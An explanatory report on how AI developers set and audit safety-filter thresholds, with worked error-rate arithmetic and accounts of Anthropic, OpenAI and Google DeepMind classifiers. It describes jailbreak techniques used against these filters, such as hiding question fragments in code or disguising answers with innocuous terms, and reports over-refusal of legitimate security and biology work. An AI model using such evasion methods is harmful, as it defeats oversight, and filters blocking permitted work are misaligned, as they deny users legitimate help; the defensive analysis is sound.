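# How AI developers calibrate safety filters: thresholds, human review, expert feedback and false-positive audits

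## What a safety filter does and how its errors are counted

A safety filter is an automated system that checks the requests people send to an AI model, or the model's answers, and acts on those it classes as harmful. The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run such filters against severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Much of the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask nearly the same question. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes harmful cyber requests as very similar to common and valuable defensive ones, and somewhat similar to ordinary programming questions. Every filter therefore stops some harmless work and lets some harmful work through. Calibrating a filter means deciding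 how much of each error to accept, measuring both, and adjusting the filter accordingly.

### Where the filters sit

The innermost protection is the model's own training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Developers can also train it to answer dual-use requests in part. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI describes training its models to give the general public high-level biological insight while withholding laboratory detail that would help a novice. Trained refusal has no numeric threshold that a developer can adjust. To make the model a little less cautious, the developer has to train it further or add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes each conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists both remedies.

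Refusal training alone does not protect well against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a filtered model, then replayed a tenth of the attackers' queries against several set-ups. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, probably because the attackers had often softened their questions. Refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14%. A filter on the request reduced it to 2%, and filters on both request and answer reduced it to 0.5%.

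Those added filters are classifiers, separate models that give each request or answer a score or a label. A filter on requests can be a language model that the developer has trained further for this one job, or a much smaller model called an activation probe, which reads the numbers that the main model computes internally while it processes the text. The main attraction of probes is that they cost less, because the main model has already computed what they need. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking all traffic with a second language model comparable in size to the main one could double the bill.

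Classifying the answer is harder because users see the text as the model writes it, and a sentence already shown can't be taken back. Sharma and colleagues had their answer classifier estimate, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer once the score passed a set level. A fault in their test system let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after a flag, which at first made one attack look like a complete success. Some answers also look harmless until one reads the question. The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), therefore used a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request, and later added a first check before it that needs less compute.

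Offline monitoring, the outermost layer, analyzes stored traffic after the model has answered. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, the developer can use slower and stronger classifiers. Anthropic uses them to look for jailbreaks that its real-time filters missed. Monitoring cannot stop the answers it examines, but it lets a developer estimate how often the real-time filters miss harmful traffic and how often they flag harmless traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explicitly mentions this use.

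The practical difference between these layers lies in how quickly a developer can adjust them. A classifier that produces a score has a threshold, the score at or above which the filter acts, and the developer can move it in minutes without training anything. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced" filters of this kind: the company may raise the sensitivity of its detection models for users who repeatedly break its rules, and lower it again after a quiet period. Offline classifiers that produce scores have thresholds too. A general-purpose language model that a developer has merely instructed to sort requests is different. In the Google DeepMind work it returned a bare verdict, with no threshold to move, and changing its behaviour meant rewriting the instructions. (One can sometimes recover a score from the probabilities such a model assigns to the words "safe" and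 "unsafe".)

Moving the threshold changes how many requests the filter stops, but not how the classifier ranks them. If a question about vaccine storage scores higher than a disguised question about weapons, any threshold that stops the weapons question also stops the vaccine question. To stop only the weapons question, developers would have to retrain the classifier or use a different one.

### The two errors and the rates built on them

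A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the filter flags. A false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Suppose, for example, that a filter checks 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 correct flags | about 5,000 false positives | about 5,095 |
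| **Not flagged** | 5 false negatives | about 994,900 correctly passed | about 994,905 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one column of the table. Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of all harmful traffic that the filter flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless traffic that it flags, here about 5,000 of 999,900, or 0.5%. Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flags that are correct, here 95 of about 5,095, or about 1.9%. Prevalence, calculated from the bottom row, is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

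Recall and the false-positive rate have to be read together. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a test of two text-only classifiers on material in images, which neither could read. Each blocked none of 100 harmful inputs, none of 100 harmless inputs chosen to be difficult, and none of 100 ordinary harmless ones, so their false-positive rates were zero only because they blocked nothing. On plain text the same classifiers did work, but how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts depended on which harmless prompts were used. One blocked harmful prompts at a rate 87 percentage points above ordinary harmless prompts, but only 22 points above the difficult ones. A false-positive rate is an average over particular traffic, so a chemist or a security engineer may meet a much higher rate than the average user of the same filter.

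Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless for judging a filter when almost all content is harmless. The filter in the table is right about 99.5% of the time, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. OpenAI's researchers met the same problem when they audited the people who labelled their training data. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that agreement between labellers and auditors can look arbitrarily high when almost everything is harmless, so they audited samples drawn from the more suspicious content instead.

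After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic expected most of the danger to come from help with long processes that need repeated interactions, as it explains in its account of the 2025 safeguards. If a filter misses five harmful conversations a day, those false negatives therefore do not amount to five weapons. A jailbreak that works once will often work again, so misses are not independent. If they were, someone who needed two harmful conversations would get both past a filter with 95% recall only once in 400 tries. Because jailbreaks can often be reused, Anthropic aims its filters above all at "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

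### Why 98 flags in 100 are wrong

An error rate of 1 in 200 may be small for one user. Somebody who holds ten harmless conversations a day would get a false flag about every three weeks, if errors fell evenly. But across 999,900 harmless conversations, the same rate produces about 5,000 false flags, while the filter correctly flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones. That is about 53 false flags for every correct one, so a flag picked at random has roughly a 98% chance of being a mistake.

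The general relation is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In this example, precision depends much more on the false-positive rate and prevalence than on recall. With the other numbers unchanged, perfect recall would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise it to about 16%. For half of all flags to be correct at the original recall, the filter could wrongly flag only one in about 10,500 harmless conversations. If 1% of the traffic were harmful, the original filter would have a precision of about 66%, and on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless it would reach 99.5%. Precision measured on a balanced benchmark is therefore almost useless for predicting precision on live traffic.

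When harm is this rare, the share of all traffic that a filter flags is nearly equal to its false-positive rate, so the flag and refusal rates that developers publish are informative. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the prototype that outsiders attacked refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over that of the unfiltered model. Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system, measured in a shadow run, in which a new filter scores live traffic and the developer records its decisions without acting on them. At a million conversations a day, those rates would stop about 440,000, 3,800 and 500 conversations. The improvement is large, although the systems differ in what they cover. But if 100 of the million conversations were harmful,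 at least 400 of the final system's 500 flags would be wrong.

A filter with a precision of 2% can still be worth using. This one reduces the harmful conversations that get through from 100 a day to 5. Whether that justifies 5,000 false flags depends on how bad the harm is and what happens to the people wrongly flagged.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Writers on safety filters use the word "calibrated" in two senses, sometimes without saying which.

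In the first sense, calibration means that a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated classifier is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measure how far classifiers fall short of this with the expected calibration error. They group predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its size. For example, if 80 of 100 predictions at 95% confidence are right, and 60 of 100 at 60% confidence are right, the gaps are 15 points and zero, and the error is 7.5 points. The nine open classifiers in their study tended to be overconfident.

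The second sense concerns the operating point, which is a filter's recall and false-positive rate at its chosen threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues write that they "calibrated" thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they mean that they moved the threshold until the filter refused one conversation in a thousand. This kind of calibration does not require a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of harm.

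A filter can be calibrated in either sense without the other. If its scores are accurate probabilities between 0 and 1, squaring both the scores and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged but makes the probabilities wrong. Accurate probabilities, in turn, do not tell a developer where to set the threshold, and the right threshold can look absurdly low. In the running example, only 1.9% of flags are correct, so if the classifier gave accurate probabilities for its live traffic, the average flagged conversation would have a 1.9% probability of harm. A developer who acted only above 50% would get far fewer false flags but miss many more of the 100 harmful conversations.

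Good ranking is a separate property. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so *Beyond AUROC* (2026) treats changes in ranking separately from changes in the share of attacks caught at the chosen threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying language model. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, even though AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. In this report, "probability calibration" refers to the first sense, and "calibrating a filter" means the wider work of setting and maintaining its operating point.

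### From content moderation to biology and cyber filters

The methods come from content moderation. OpenAI's 2022 system scored text in eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus three severe subcategories. It served both OpenAI and customers who wanted control over sensitive material. The categories were rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, or 400 and 170 in a million, so the invented figure of 100 in a million is roughly realistic for rare harms. Over the next two years researchers released open "guard models", language models adapted to label both requests and answers as safe or unsafe.

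In 2025 the focus of safety filters shifted from offensive text to dangerous expertise. In May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with real-time classifiers on requests and answers, aimed at first only at biological weapons, and acknowledged that false positives were "inevitable". A month later, OpenAI described monitors across all its products that block biological answers that look unsafe and trigger an automated review, with human review where needed. Cyber filters followed. Google DeepMind's probe research informed the filters it put into Gemini, and by 2026 Anthropic was blocking two kinds of cyber request on its Opus and Sonnet models: work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened the safety margin, which is the range of probably harmless requests it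 deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones.

Calibrating such a filter starts with written rules and labelled examples, because the developer must decide what counts as harmful before filling in the table. The developer then decides what a flag will trigger and sets the threshold accordingly, because a refused answer disrupts a user more than a silent note to a reviewer does. It then tests the filter on real traffic. Once the filter is running, reviewers read flagged sessions, professional users report work it has blocked, and auditors estimate how many flags are false. The developer uses their findings to change the filter and records the failures that remain.

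## Writing the rules and labelling the examples

A flag counts as a false positive only if the rules classify the conversation as harmless, so a developer can lower its false-positive rate by changing its rules instead of the filter. The filter in the running example produces 95 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones a day. Suppose 2,000 of the false flags are for security professionals who want help writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. If the developer rewrites its rules to forbid exploit writing for everyone, those 2,000 flags become correct. Precision rises from 1.9% to about 41% and the false-positive rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.3%, although the filter stops the same conversations as before.

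Much of what users experience as overblocking therefore depends on decisions a developer makes before setting any threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed set of these decisions for the cyber filter on Claude Fable 5.

### Four categories of cyber request

The scheme that Anthropic published runs from the most clearly dangerous requests to the most clearly harmless.

| Category | Two examples | Reason for the line | Fable 5's filter in July 2026 |
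|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Writing ransomware; hiding malware from antivirus software | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Meant to block all of it |
| **High-risk dual use** | Penetration testing (an agreed attack on a client's systems); writing exploits | Professionals do this daily, but only identity and permission distinguish it from a real attack | Meant to block it for now |
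| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Use tends towards defence | Allows many requests, blocks a large fraction |
| **Benign** | Debugging; installing security patches | Little or no chance of abuse | Not meant to block it |

Even the prohibited category contains some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly evade detection software or copy data out of a network, usually to test whether an attacker could. It forbids both because they can do great harm and appear often in real attacks. The category also affects who can get an exception. On its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic did not let security professionals apply through its verification program to have blocks on prohibited uses adjusted.

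A request for help with a penetration test can read the same whether or not the client has agreed to the test. A classifier that is given only the text cannot distinguish the two cases, so Anthropic expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to "known good actors".

Searching code for vulnerabilities can be high or low risk, and Anthropic decides which by looking at what other models can do. If many widely available models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 does little to hinder attackers and stops defenders from fixing it. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, the block denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The test is sensible but hard to apply in real time, because nobody knows which flaws a search will find until the model has run it.

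The line between high-risk and low-risk dual use also moves as other tools improve. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A request can likewise move from high-risk to low-risk even if neither its wording nor Fable 5 changes.

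Developers may block a request even if they rate it low-risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that Amazon researchers used to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block the technique, and accepted that it would mistakenly flag more routine coding and debugging. The company regarded the behaviour as part of its safety margin.

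The scheme does not cover some activities, including game cheating, web scraping and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers block some of these. If the cyber filter flags such a scam, the flag counts as a false positive under the scheme, even though Anthropic may well want another safeguard to stop the scam.

### From a constitution to a classifier

A classifier needs many thousands of examples to learn such lines, and real harmful conversations are rare. Anthropic generates most of its examples from a constitution, a set of rules written in ordinary language. The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues published has one list of harmful content and one of harmless content. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponizing the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on their sale.

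The harmless list is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and water treatment, and unrelated topics such as gardening. It also includes phishing, fake identity documents and other crimes, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. A few entries use words from the harmful list in innocent settings: purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production, and getting into a college laboratory. These entries are meant to make the classifier less likely to treat "purify" or "scale up" as a sign of a weapon.

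Sharma and colleagues turned the lists into a classifier as follows:

1. They had a "helpful-only" model, one without refusal training, write requests for each topic on both lists, and then harmful and harmless answers.
2. They used another language model to remove any refusals that had slipped in.
3. They multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
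4. They trained a language model on the result, together with a pool of ordinary harmless conversations.
5. They tested it on new attacks and on real traffic.

In preliminary experiments, they also looked for harmless topics that one version refused too often, added those topics to the harmless list and retrained, which reduced false positives.

The harmless list also helped the classifiers detect attacks. Adding examples generated from it to the ordinary pool improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the team chose thresholds that kept false positives under a limit. A classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay under that limit, so it misses more attacks.

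The model a developer starts from can affect what a classifier treats as harmful. Classifiers built on a model that had already had safety training did worse than those built on a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach a model to treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas their constitution distinguishes harmful discussion from harmless discussion.

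Synthetic examples are already labelled, because the developer asked for a harmful or a harmless one. This saves work, but the labels can be wrong. In one pipeline, an automated attacker produced prompts that were labelled harmful even when the model's reply did not answer the harmful question. Classifiers trained on all of them refused too much. The pipeline's "benign" questions about dangerous topics came so close to the forbidden categories that the team left them out of its later system. When Anthropic described the next generation of classifiers in 2026, it nonetheless suggested creating targeted examples to teach exactly where the boundary lies. Correctly labelled examples close to the boundary are probably the most instructive, but labelling errors there probably also do the most damage.

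Synthetic tests have a related weakness. They measure how well a classifier learned what its makers had in mind, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will handle a nuclear engineering student's questions. Anthropic reported that in a preliminary synthetic test, its classifier for nuclear-weapons queries detected 94.8% of the harmful ones with no false positives, and labelled 96.2% of all exchanges correctly. If every error was a miss, about 73% of the test exchanges were harmful, a much larger share than in live traffic.

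### Rewriting the biology rules

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and replaced that rule in August 2026 after several weeks of work, described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It made new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, fell by about 85%.

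The new rules allow far more everyday questions, such as what a blood test means, far more coursework, and more help for clinicians. Professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggers the fallback. Anthropic's examples show why a list of topics cannot separate good research from bad. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

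Anthropic does not report recall figures from before and after the change, or how often its experts disagreed. The published account therefore shows that the new filter blocks less, but readers have to trust that it still catches about as much of what it is meant to catch.

### Labels and how far people agree on them

Live conversations come without labels, so people have to read and label examples. Developers usually start by writing guidelines that define each category and settle common doubtful cases, such as dangerous details in a novel. Two or more labellers then judge each example without seeing one another's answers, and the developer measures how often they agree.

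Raw agreement can flatter them. Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 borderline conversations. Both call 20 harmful, both call 60 harmless, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%. But each of them called 30% of the conversations harmful, and two people who labelled at random at that rate would agree on 58%: both would say "harmful" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "harmless" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two labellers, corrects for this by dividing their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

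kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa also shows when agreement is inflated because harm is rare, a problem OpenAI's researchers encountered. If two labellers each mark a random 1% of conversations as harmful, they will agree 98% of the time, but their kappa will be about zero.

A low kappa, meaning little agreement between labellers beyond chance, can result from careless labelling or vague guidelines. An expert, such as a virologist or a penetration tester, decides the examples that labellers disagree on. Ideally the expert also adds the reason to the guidelines, so that labellers agree next time. If the experts disagree too, more labelling won't help because the rule is unclear, and someone with authority over the policy has to decide.

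The settled items become a fixed reference set, often called a golden set. The developer keeps it out of training and scores every new version of the filter on it. When the rules change, the labels have to change too, or a filter that follows the new rules will seem to make errors. OpenAI ran into a similar problem when it reused its 2022 moderation test set three years later and had to adapt one of its current policies to fit the old labels.

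Disagreement among labellers limits how small a measured error rate can be. On the 20 split conversations in the example above, any filter can match only one of the two labellers. Even an ideal filter would therefore disagree with a labeller on 10% of the 100 conversations, averaged across the two. Experts break the ties, but if another expert would have decided some of them differently, part of the measured error still comes from the labels.

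Wrong labels can also make a low false-positive rate look much higher. If a test set has 10,000 conversations labelled harmless and 100 of them are in fact harmful, a perfect filter would flag those 100 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter in the running example would flag 95 of the 100 and about 50 of the others, so its rate would appear to be about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

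In unselected live traffic the greater damage is to recall. Suppose that labellers recognize all 100 harmful conversations in a million but also mark one harmless conversation in every thousand as harmful. They would report about 1,100 harmful conversations. The filter caught 95 of the real ones and, by chance, about 5 of the rest, so its measured recall would be about 9% instead of 95%. (Nobody labels a million conversations by hand, but a random sample would give the same proportions.)

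### Classifiers that read the rules at run time

Retraining takes time, and a developer can avoid it by giving the written policy to a language model each time the model judges a text. OpenAI released two open models for this purpose in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller 20b version. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as reasoning models that interpret whatever policy the developer supplies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* says their advantage over a fixed classifier trained on a large labelled dataset is that developers can update the policy quickly. A developer would still have to do much of the work on the biology rules, including deciding where to draw the line, consulting experts and checking the result against a reference set.

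The developer loses some accuracy and a good deal of computing time. OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the golden set on every policy. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model did this on 46.3% of texts, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal equivalent, and 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would match all seven on only 48% of texts.

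OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still do better than a model that is only given instructions, particularly on complex risks. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that their trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than a larger instructed model, even when that model received 32 worked examples. Both comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

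OpenAI also uses the two approaches together. Small, fast classifiers pick out the content for Safety Reasoner to assess, and Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so the user doesn't have to wait.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which can help a developer find an ambiguous sentence in its policy. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy. The reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the policy required a flag, although it is a useful clue to why the model flagged something.

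### Filter errors and disputed rules

When a professional complains about blocked work, the developer needs to know whether its rules allow that work. If they do, the block is a false positive, a filter error. If they don't, the filter worked as intended, and the complaint is about a disputed rule, meaning one that itself blocks legitimate work.

Sharma and colleagues wrote a rule that is clearly open to this dispute. It flags every conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, because attackers use codes to hide harmful answers from a classifier. But it also catches a novelist who teaches the model a language she is inventing for her characters. Better training examples would not help her, because a classifier that followed the rule perfectly would still block her.

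Safety-margin blocks on benign work are false positives in this sense, even though Anthropic accepts them in advance, because the work falls into a category that Anthropic would prefer to allow. A better classifier could remove these errors.

Complaints about a filter often mix clear errors with cases that are harder to judge. In April 2026 SC Media, drawing on The Register, reported a surge of complaints about the filter on Claude Opus 4.7. Users said Claude had refused prompts in Russian, which looks like a filter error, since a rule against chemical weapons or ransomware gives no reason to refuse a language. Some customers said the filter ignored cyber exemptions Anthropic had approved. That is also an error, although the fault may lie in the software that passes the exemption to the filter rather than in the classifier. Blocked material from security courses is harder to sort, because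 an explanation of how attacks work is ordinary education, but a lab exercise may ask the student to write an exploit. These are users' accounts, and sorting them properly would require the conversations and the rules in force at the time.

Filter errors and disputed rules also need different remedies. A developer can reduce filter errors with better examples, a better classifier or a different threshold. But if the rules forbid a penetration tester's work, a more accurate classifier will only block it more reliably. To allow that work, the developer has to change the rule or offer verified access, which gives checked users looser settings. The dispute was still open in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research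 tasks.

Published statistics do not always separate rule changes from improvements in the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a 60% reduction in cyber false positives, which comes partly from the company now letting the model search for vulnerabilities. Under the July scheme, it was correct to block a search for flaws that only Fable could find. Allowing those searches helps defenders, but it changes the rule, so the 60% figure does not show how much the classifier itself improved.

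Malware analysis shows how hard it can be for outsiders to make this distinction. In July, Anthropic listed malware reverse engineering among the benign uses that Fable 5's filter was not meant to block. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that safety classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on generally available models, and advised professionals whose work was blocked to apply for verification. In a later version of the page, Anthropic lists malware analysis among the tasks open to verified defenders and admits that its classifiers still block some allowed work. An analyst whose request was blocked that autumn could not tell whether the filter had made a mistake or Anthropic had changed what it was meant to block.

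## Deciding what happens when the filter fires

The filter in the running example flags about 5,000 harmless conversations a day. If a flag only adds a record to a log, the people in those conversations notice nothing. If a flag blocks the response, they get no answer, and if it suspends the account, thousands of them lose access to the model. The harm from a false positive depends on the action, even when the classifier and threshold stay the same, so a developer has to choose the action before judging whether a threshold is too strict.

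### From logging to suspension

| Action | Cost to a harmless user | What it denies a harmful user |
|---|---|---|
| **Log only** | Some privacy | Nothing at the time, though the record may lead to a later restriction |
| **Warn** | An interruption, and perhaps worry about the account | Nothing, though some people will give up |
| **Fall back to a weaker model** | The difference in quality between the two models | Whatever only the stronger model can do |
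| **Refuse** | The answer | The answer, until another wording gets through |
| **End the session** | The answer and the work built up in the conversation | The chance to keep pressing in the same conversation |
| **Restrict the account** | All later work that the restriction covers | All later help, until the person opens another account |

Logging has drawbacks even for people whose work the filter never flags. To run Fable 5's new classifiers, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a policy violation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft restricted the model internally for this reason. The other Claude models Microsoft used ran under rules that forbid such storage.

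An attacker who gets a refusal learns that the wording failed and can try another. In the 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues, some attackers approached a harmful question gradually over several turns. Ending the session makes such an attacker start again, but a false positive would also make a programmer start again after spending an afternoon explaining a codebase to the model.

Developers usually combine several actions and reserve the severe ones for cases with stronger evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a filter on a coding model that can send risky requests to a less capable model. Depending on the product and the circumstances, OpenAI may also warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. In the running example, a single flag is correct only 1.9% of the time, which may justify a closer look but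 is very weak grounds for a ban.

### Two-stage filters

The closer look can be automatic too. In a two-stage filter, a classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, whose result determines whether the filter acts. A false positive at the first stage uses some extra compute and perhaps causes a short delay, so the developer can set the first classifier's threshold low.

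The filter in the running example could have a first stage with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and a second stage that keeps 96% of the harmful conversations it receives and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **All conversations** | 100 | 999,900 |
| **Passed on by the first stage** | 99 | about 50,000 |
| **Flagged by the second stage** | 95 | about 5,000 |

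Overall recall is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 95%, and the overall false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If the first stage refused requests itself, it would stop ten times as many harmless conversations to catch four more of every 100 harmful ones.

Using two stages can save a lot of computing. Suppose the second stage takes 100 times as much computing per conversation as the first, and count one second-stage check as one unit. Running the second stage on all the traffic would take 1,000,000 units. The two-stage filter uses 10,000 units for the first stage and about 50,000 for the second, a saving of 94%.

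The second stage never receives the harmful conversation that the first stage missed, so overall recall cannot exceed 99%. The developer also has to measure the second stage on the conversations that reach it, because the 50,000 harmless ones already look suspicious and are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. A developer that found a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and applied it to these 50,000 conversations would expect 500 false flags a day and get 5,000.

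The first stage of OpenAI's cyber monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex only detects whether content is related to cybersecurity. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the content is harmful, high-risk dual use or neither. A security engineer's work will therefore nearly always go to the second stage. OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cyber-related content. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second stage had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision on users' prompts, and 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision on the model's answers. The 90% and 77.8% can't be multiplied to estimate the share of bad prompts the whole monitor catches, because they come from different test sets and the 90% refers to all cyber content, most of it presumably harmless.

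### The two Constitutional Classifiers papers

In the system that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, a flag from either the request classifier or the answer classifier stopped the exchange without further review. The researchers invited 405 people to attack the prototype version, which refused about 44% of traffic, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours.

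Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best attacks mostly exploited how answers were graded. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write at such length that the answer earned points for technical detail.

These attackers never tested the later version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, so the 2025 paper showed resistance to determined people and a low refusal rate in different systems. Sharma and colleagues tested the later version on automatically assembled jailbreaks, and it cut the share that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. It also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and a version with different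 rules refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The January 2026 successor paper by Cunningham and colleagues addressed two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could hide a forbidden question from the request classifier by scattering fragments of it through computer code. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a classifier that never saw the question would miss it. The team therefore moved to a single classifier for the whole exchange, then reduced the computation it needed in two steps.

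| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate request and answer classifiers** | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| **One classifier for the whole exchange** | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| **Small language model, then a larger one** | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| **Activation probe, then probe and language model together** | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

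A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, or more.

In the final design, an activation probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The filter then acts on a weighted average of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If it could refuse requests by itself, scientists would be wrongly refused more often, but in this design most of its mistakes only trigger a second check.

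Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Only part of the saving comes from having two stages. The third design in the table cost 5.4 times less than the second, but newer models and more efficient software for the larger classifier had already made it three times cheaper. The small language model at the front accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, and the probe eliminated nearly all of that.

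The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The drop from that figure is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Most of the fall from 0.38% probably came from other changes, such as different rules, thresholds and traffic.

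The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attack queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. They had found none for the preceding two-stage design either, but expert attackers outside the reward program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

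### Fallback at Anthropic and OpenAI

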